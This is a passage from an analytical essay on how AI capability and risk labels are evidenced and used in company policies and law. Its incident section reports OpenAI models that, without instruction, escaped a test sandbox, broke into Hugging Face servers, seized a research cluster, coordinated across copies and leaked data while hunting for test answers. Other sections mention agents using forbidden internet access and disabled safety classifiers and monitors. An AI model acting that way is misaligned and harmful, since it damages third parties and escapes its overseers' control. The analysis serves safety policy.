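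These are impressive results for a method that anyone can inspect, but a score of 0.75 on new benchmarks means that the program puts one such pair in four in the wrong order. That may be good enough for choosing a model for routine work, but it is too weak to assure a regulator that a model will fail at a particular dangerous task. The score on new benchmarks matters here because a new kind of cyberattack is more like a new benchmark than a familiar task.

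ADeLe also needs harder questions to test the strongest models fully. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few extremely hard ones. Ability scores above 5 partly reflect the curve's built-in assumption that any model's success rate falls to zero by level 20.

ADeLe provides no evidence about harm. None of its scales covers hacking, and the questions are all text. A model that can answer a hard question about network security may still be unable to work through an attack for hours, recover from its mistakes and avoid detection. The predictions are also for a model working alone, so they leave out the user's skill and any safeguards. An evaluator could write similar scales for hacking, such as how many flaws an attack has to combine or how stealthy the attacker has to be. The resulting levels would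 still describe ability, and linking them to real-world effects would require separate evidence.

### From ability to real-world effect

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one of the most realistic so far. From June to August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled recovering a virus from its genetic material. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

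In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

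In AISI's earlier study, AI made beginners far more likely to write feasible instructions for recovering a virus. Beginners in the laboratory trial gained much less, if anything, so a large effect on a written test may be small in laboratory work.

The result is weaker evidence that AI gives no help. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, and a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of such a low rate. The range for the pooled estimate also includes a doubling. The trial covers only beginners using models from mid-2025. A year later, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some other people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

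To support "Limited in cyber", a trial would need to include beginners and people who already have some of the skills, because a model that can't guide a beginner through an attack may still save an experienced criminal weeks of work. The organizers would also have to repeat the trial as models improve, which is expensive when each one takes months.

Companies can also compare forecasts with what happens after release. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it write new replies to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and counted how many broke OpenAI's content rules. When OpenAI tested this method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This method measures behavior rather than capability, but a company could check claims about misuse the same way. It would predict how often people will successfully use a model for serious attacks,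 then publish the prediction alongside the number of successful attacks it later detects.

A lack of known attacks only weakly supports a label. If *n* independent attempts at misuse all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 attempts and 1% for 300. But companies seldom know how many people have tried, and successful criminals have strong reason to keep quiet.

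### From effect to decision

Even an accurate estimate of a model's expected harm doesn't determine whether to release it, because someone also has to weigh the benefits and alternatives. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 partly because the models seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gives defenders a head start. If that is right, releasing a High model could reduce harm overall. Releasing a Limited model could still be a bad decision if it is dangerous in another domain.

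As evidence for this step, a developer should compare the results it expects from full release, limited access and delay, and later show whether those expectations were right. A capability level helps least with this step because it is the same under all three options.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident can provide outside evidence about a label because nobody designed it to test that label. In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and no person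 had directed them to do any of this.

OpenAI at first attributed the break-in to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to its August findings, the unreleased model, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, drove the main intrusion. Copies of Sol had a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and putting some private test data in a public place.

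OpenAI had published Sol's cybersecurity level, High, on July 9, two days before the models began running code on Hugging Face's servers. High covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, as well as automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, so Sol's known part in the incident fits the label. OpenAI had ruled out Critical because Sol couldn't, by itself, turn the flaws it found in well-defended software into a complete working attack. Repeating an attack that other agents had worked out doesn't contradict that finding.

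OpenAI's findings don't include a cybersecurity level for the research model. Its conduct was at least High, and there is a serious argument that it was Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several specialists who thought the models had reached Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought this could be disputed, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this incident qualified. The specialists spoke in July, before OpenAI distinguished the two models' roles.

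The research model comes closer to meeting the other criterion for Critical, a new strategy for attacking hardened targets. The agents had a narrow goal, found their own way to it through two companies' systems and used previously unknown flaws. It is unclear whether those systems were "hardened" and whether the strategy was new. On the public evidence, "cannot be ruled out" would have been the right verdict for this model.

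A level should state how many copies of the model worked together in the tests and whether they could communicate. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately found a way to share their discoveries and divide up the work. In the tests that ruled out Critical for Sol, the main obstacle was deciding which leads deserved more effort. A large group can pursue many leads at once, so it may get past an obstacle that stops a single agent.

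After any incident like this, investigators need to distinguish a wrong label from a failure of safeguards. The label was wrong if the model did something its level excludes. The safeguards failed if the model did something its level allows but they should have stopped. OpenAI has made this easier by assessing capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, so investigators can compare each with what happened.

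For Sol, the evidence points to the safeguards. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off, for this test, the filters its public products use to block hacking. It also wasn't running the system that monitors models' written reasoning. When OpenAI later ran that system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a separate test built after the incident, ChatGPT's setup and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Their ability presumably hardly changed, so models at the same capability level can behave very differently.

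For the research model, the fault may have been that it was not rated Critical in time. That rating would have required safeguards during development, which could have changed the test conditions. But stricter monitoring at the High level would also have caught the problem.

Some of the evidence behind the labels did point towards such an attack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several independent sets of tests had already found that leading models could discover flaws in real software and take over realistic networks. This supports using test scores to predict what models can do to real systems, at least for models running without safeguards. But Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and a forecast made beforehand would have been stronger evidence. The tests also measured what models could do if told to attack, so they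 gave much less warning that models would attack a real company without being told to.

### How much evidence each use needs

Kane's principle that bolder claims need more evidence implies a different standard for each use of a level. The three standards below are inferences from that principle, except for the cited examples of what OpenAI or others have done.

A developer that publishes a level needs evidence that the model's test performance reflects wider ability. It should report the scores with their margins of error, how well graders agreed, how much results varied between runs, and how the model did on tasks written after its training. It should also state the test conditions, including the tools, the token limit and the number of agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card already provides part of this by showing how scores change with reasoning effort. Labeling a model "safe" or "dangerous" also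 requires evidence about real-world effects. Without that evidence, the developer should describe only what the model can do.

Internal precautions need much less evidence. One credible warning that the developer can't explain should be enough to isolate a model or add monitoring, because the developer can undo these measures if the warning proves false. OpenAI acted on this basis with Astra in August, but it had missed an earlier chance to stop and investigate, which didn't require a validated capability level. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet use and an agent posting messages where it shouldn't, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

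A binding legal decision, such as a ban on release or an official approval, needs evidence for all four steps:

- Independent evaluators should reproduce the main results, with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
- They should use tasks that the developer hasn't seen, and record their predictions before running them.
- A controlled trial should cover the people most likely to misuse the model, unless a confirmed incident already shows what it can do in practice.
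- The authority should compare the model with tools that are already available, consider less drastic options, and publish its reasons so that others can challenge them.

Some of these requirements can already be met. SecureBio tested a version of Sol without refusals before its release, and ADeLe makes it possible to record predictions for text questions. Trials are the hardest requirement to meet, because a model may be out of date before its trial finishes. If waiting would be dangerous, an authority could issue a temporary order based on the evidence that justifies internal precautions and set a short deadline for gathering the rest.

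An approval should also lapse when the developer gives the model new tools, raises its token limit or lets many copies work together. Any of these changes could make a Limited model more capable, even if the model itself stays the same.

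## What happens when a label triggers a rule

Once a company or government attaches a duty to a level, developers start to care which side of the boundary their models fall on. Suppose a developer must spend $10 million on safeguards and delay release by two months if its model solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 59 is almost identical, but its developer saves $10 million and avoids the delay.

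The developer can respond by making the model less capable, for instance by leaving hacking guides out of the training data. That may be the rule's purpose. But the developer could also weaken the model only on the kinds of task in the test, and the score would then be a poor measure of hacking ability in general. Businesses react to boundaries this way. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and France has unusually many firms with 49.

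Testing a model again is easier than changing it. If a model is equally likely to score above or below the boundary, one test gives the developer a 50% chance of the result it wants, and three independent tests give it an 87.5% chance of that result at least once. A rule with consequences therefore has to state how many tests count and how to combine their results, which matters much less when the score is only for information.

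The developer can also try to move the boundary so that its new model falls just below it. Whoever sets the boundary decides which companies must pay for safeguards, and the companies that know most about where it should go have money at stake. A company that already has good safeguards might want a low boundary that forces its competitors to build the same ones.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

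A fixed trigger makes a duty predictable. If a developer knows a year ahead that any model able to complete a certain attack will need protection against theft, it can start building that protection before it has the model. Outsiders can also check whether the developer followed the rule. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, so finishing a round three days late was a identifiable lapse, which it would not have been under a rule that required only "regular" tests. Anthropic disclosed the delay in October 2024.

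The same episode shows a drawback of rigid rules. Anthropic thought the extra three days had improved the tests, because staff used the time to get better performance out of the models. It also found that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and it extended the interval to six months.

Discretion lets a company correct a boundary that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation. If Anthropic was right, the original rule would have wasted money and effort. But when a company relaxes its own rule, an outsider can't easily tell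 whether it is fixing a mistake or making an excuse to avoid the requirement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects that an AI company will change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below. He would still like companies to honour thresholds they have come to think are mistaken, because they will be tempted to rationalize when a release is close. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since a rule that can never be loosened has to start out weak, but he wants a much higher bar for changing one in response to a pending event.

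A company could get most of both advantages by allowing itself to tighten a rule at any time but loosen it only for models it hasn't begun to train, or only after outside reviewers have published their view. It would sometimes apply safeguards it didn't need, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a rule people can rely on.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of fixed triggers because the company used them for more than two years and then explained why it was dropping many of them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk to an acceptable level.

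Under what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment, the company had to apply the matching ASL safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. Anthropic says the rule put useful pressure on its staff. To meet the ASL-3 standard, they built better classifiers. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous content.

The thresholds did less to persuade other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would convince them to act as well. Instead it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as it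 had with Opus 4, but being unable to rule out the risk was a weak argument for asking competitors to do the same.

The rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, that crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself used this incentive as an argument for changing the policy.

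A company can soften an if-then rule by changing what the rule requires as well as the threshold that triggers it. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic kept the threshold the same but narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasonably argued that the relevant biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that these people were more likely to get around the safeguards with clever prompts than to steal the model.

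### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced most of this system with version 3.0 of the policy, which keeps capability thresholds but separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version of the year, has the same structure. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

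| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, for people with basic training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
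| AI with enough access and ability to sabotage important work | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

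Few duties in the middle column could stop a release. Those in the right-hand column are much more demanding, but Anthropic says it can't commit to them unilaterally.

Two new documents partly make up for the weakened rules. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Some fixed triggers for reporting remain. For example, if Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

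Anthropic says it made the change partly because ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. It also says a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for higher levels. It cites a report in which the research organization RAND called its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

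Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a real problem, but any company in a race can use the same argument to justify almost any release. Anthropic limits the argument a little by promising to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgement of what its rivals are doing.

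Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps regulators, but a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will not. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

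But a footnote weakened the old promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment that the company wouldn't follow. They particularly value the coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main remaining objection is that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

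An honest weak rule is probably better than a strong one nobody expects the company to keep. The new policy also makes it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because the label now has weaker consequences, and this should make the labels more truthful. A government that wants a threshold to stop a dangerous release can't weaken the consequences in the same way. To counter the developer's incentive to stay silent, it will have to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

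### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research. In early 2026, a model reached the lower of its two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

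Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Williams and Freund note that the single threshold in its place was essentially the old upper one, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it had not simply avoided the work. But the boundary for the next model was much higher than the one Opus 4.6 had almost reached.

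Anthropic has since redefined the new threshold twice. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it in either of two ways:

1. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

Progress compounds, so "twice the rate" means two years' worth of gains in one year. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so to double the rate, a developer would have to achieve roughly that much in one year.

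Under Anthropic's July revision, AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not count toward this part of the threshold. Suppose that, without AI help, progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain each year to a threefold gain, but AI doubles the speed, so two threefold gains fit into one year and the yearly gain is ninefold again. AI has had a large effect, but the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. That is a sensible reading of the danger, but it means a company can depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing this part of the threshold.

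In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that in August, Anthropic reported that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. The models could have met the old one.

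Mowshowitz thinks a world where scarce expertise is no longer a barrier is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about looking only at that one. The revised threshold may well be better, but a company that rewrites a definition when its models are close to meeting it will look self-serving even if it is right. Anthropic could address this by publishing whether each new model meets the threshold under both the old and the new wording for a year or so after a change.

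Outside review also helps, at least when reviewers have access to enough evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two groups of experts had much of the same evidence and still disagreed about the label. If a costly duty had depended on that threshold, their disagreement would have had large financial consequences.

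The terms of a review affect how much it can achieve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously, and readers would never learn of a blocked review. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

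### "Very low" and "low"

Risk Reports label levels of risk rather than levels of capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model here is one that acts in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable, or that conflict with Anthropic's written principles for its models.

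According to The Next Web, Anthropic chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its own arguments, though it thought they probably still supported "very low". Anthropic asked an instance of Claude with access to internal messages to review the draft, and it reported that senior people had argued on both sides.

In this case, the two words differed mainly in how far Anthropic trusted its own reasoning. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating for that reason. He mentions tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet and, on three occasions, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Having missed this, Anthropic should be less sure that it would notice something worse.

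The report's rating method makes the words harder to interpret. It breaks the risk into parts and assesses each by how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the safeguards would miss. Many of the supporting claims are also in words rather than numbers. The report describes one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", for example, and the company as "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from another.

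Multiplying the probabilities that such words stand for can produce very different answers. If one reader takes them to mean a 1% chance of a serious problem, a 5% chance that it leads to catastrophe and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, the product is 0.01%. If another reader takes the same words to mean 5%, 20% and 50%, the product is 0.5%, fifty times as high. Even people who write such phrases together can disagree about what they mean. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

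Mowshowitz noticed another difficulty with adding the parts. The report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall risk could never have been "very low".

Anthropic changed a second rating, this time after learning a new fact. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent. Staff then read the 62 high-risk conversations that had come neither from its own teams nor from deliberate safety testing,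 along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it published at the time.

Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 label and accepted the duty that came with it, but part of its traffic went without the required protection for eleven months. Even when a level triggers the right rule, the rule may achieve little unless someone checks that the safeguards are running.

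METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This criticism concerns the rigour of the argument and doesn't imply that the risk was high.

Anthropic could make risk labels such as "very low" and "low" more useful by publishing a numerical range for each, as the UN's climate panel does. The panel uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33% and "very unlikely" for those up to 10%. The ranges for catastrophe would have to be far lower, and Anthropic couldn't measure the probabilities precisely, but readers could still tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" meant twice the risk or a hundred times. The company should report its confidence separately, for example as "very low risk, with less confidence than in February".

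### Tiers in law

Legislators can't rely on a company's goodwill, so they prefer triggers that a court can check. Under the two best-known AI laws, computing power determines who is covered, and the developer then decides what counts as a dangerous capability.

| Rule | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Who chooses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Legislators, though the Commission can change it |
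| EU code of practice | A model reaching a tier that the developer has defined | Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is | The developer |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Training that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Legislators |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same amount of training, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Legislators for size, the developer for capability |

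The EU law combines a fixed threshold with discretion. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. This is a good design because most developers can tell from the threshold whether the rule applies to them, and the exceptions cover cases in which computing power is a poor guide to capability.

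Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, a developer normally defines measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. But a developer can meet that last condition by adding a tier so high that no model will reach it for years, and the code doesn't fix where "acceptable" risk ends. The protection that the tiers provide therefore depends on how hard the Commission presses developers to justify their choices.

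California's SB 53 concerns incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves each large developer to set its own thresholds for when a model could do this. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilization of global systems, and the company handles California's definition in a separate document. Readers comparing the two documents therefore need to check which definition each one uses.

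A developer in California may rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer can still move a boundary, but doing so quietly is harder. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what safeguards cost the developer in the example at the start. For a large company, damage to its reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

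Both laws rely on frameworks that developers write, so the quality of those frameworks matters. In 2025 SaferAI graded twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

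These scores are useful for finding gaps, but because they are averages, a company can make up for the lack of a pause threshold by describing its committees well. SaferAI also graded what companies wrote, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its document suggests. The criteria favour numerical risk limits, which SaferAI has long recommended but some specialists think premature. Several of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

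### Borrowing levels from other dangerous technologies

If developers are badly placed to set the boundaries that restrict them, governments could do it instead. The "Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI", a US proposal from late 2026, would have the government set hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. Both systems offer useful lessons, but neither fits AI very well.

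Nuclear categories are based on a physical quantity. International guidance calls for the strictest protection for 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, and less strict protection for smaller amounts. The exact threshold could be moved, since 1.9 kilograms is also dangerous, but whether a bomb is possible depends on the amount of material, which an inspector can weigh. AI has no such quantity. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, and it predicts capability only loosely. An inspector also can't detect a stolen model by looking for missing material, as with plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

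Biosafety is the closer comparison, and Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels on it. US laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which describe containment, while a separate scale of risk groups describes how dangerous a microbe is. The two don't always match. HIV is usually in the second-highest risk group, but a hospital can test patients' blood for it at the second-lowest level of containment, because testing a sample is less dangerous than growing large amounts of the virus. A government could do the same by grading a model's capability and then setting safeguards according to who will use the model and for what.

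The comparison with biosafety fails partly because AI hazards can change faster. Specialists know how dangerous a microbe is largely from the people it has infected, and it seldom becomes much worse within a few months, whereas a model can become more capable overnight. A government that set hazard levels for AI would therefore need a way to regrade models quickly. Biosafety rules are also designed for microbes that stay in the building, while AI companies intend to let millions of people use their models.

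OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds informed by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> )

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, so lower perplexity is better.

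Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because a developer can calculate it during training, long before the model can attempt a simulated attack, and because it changes smoothly as models improve. Unlike computing power, it measures something the model can do, so it would reflect a more efficient training method. But two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A model that saw the text in training would look better than it is. Perplexity also misses much of the effect of later training. Training a model to follow instructions or use tools can make it far more useful to an attacker while slightly worsening its predictions of ordinary text.

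A model's perplexity on a secret, shared set of texts makes more sense as a trigger for testing, much like the EU's limit on computing power. Letting it decide a release by itself would be risky. A developer whose model reached a certain perplexity would have to run the full capability evaluations, and those results would determine the safeguards. An error in the perplexity figure would then lead to an unnecessary round of tests or a late one, which is easier to correct than a wrongly released model.
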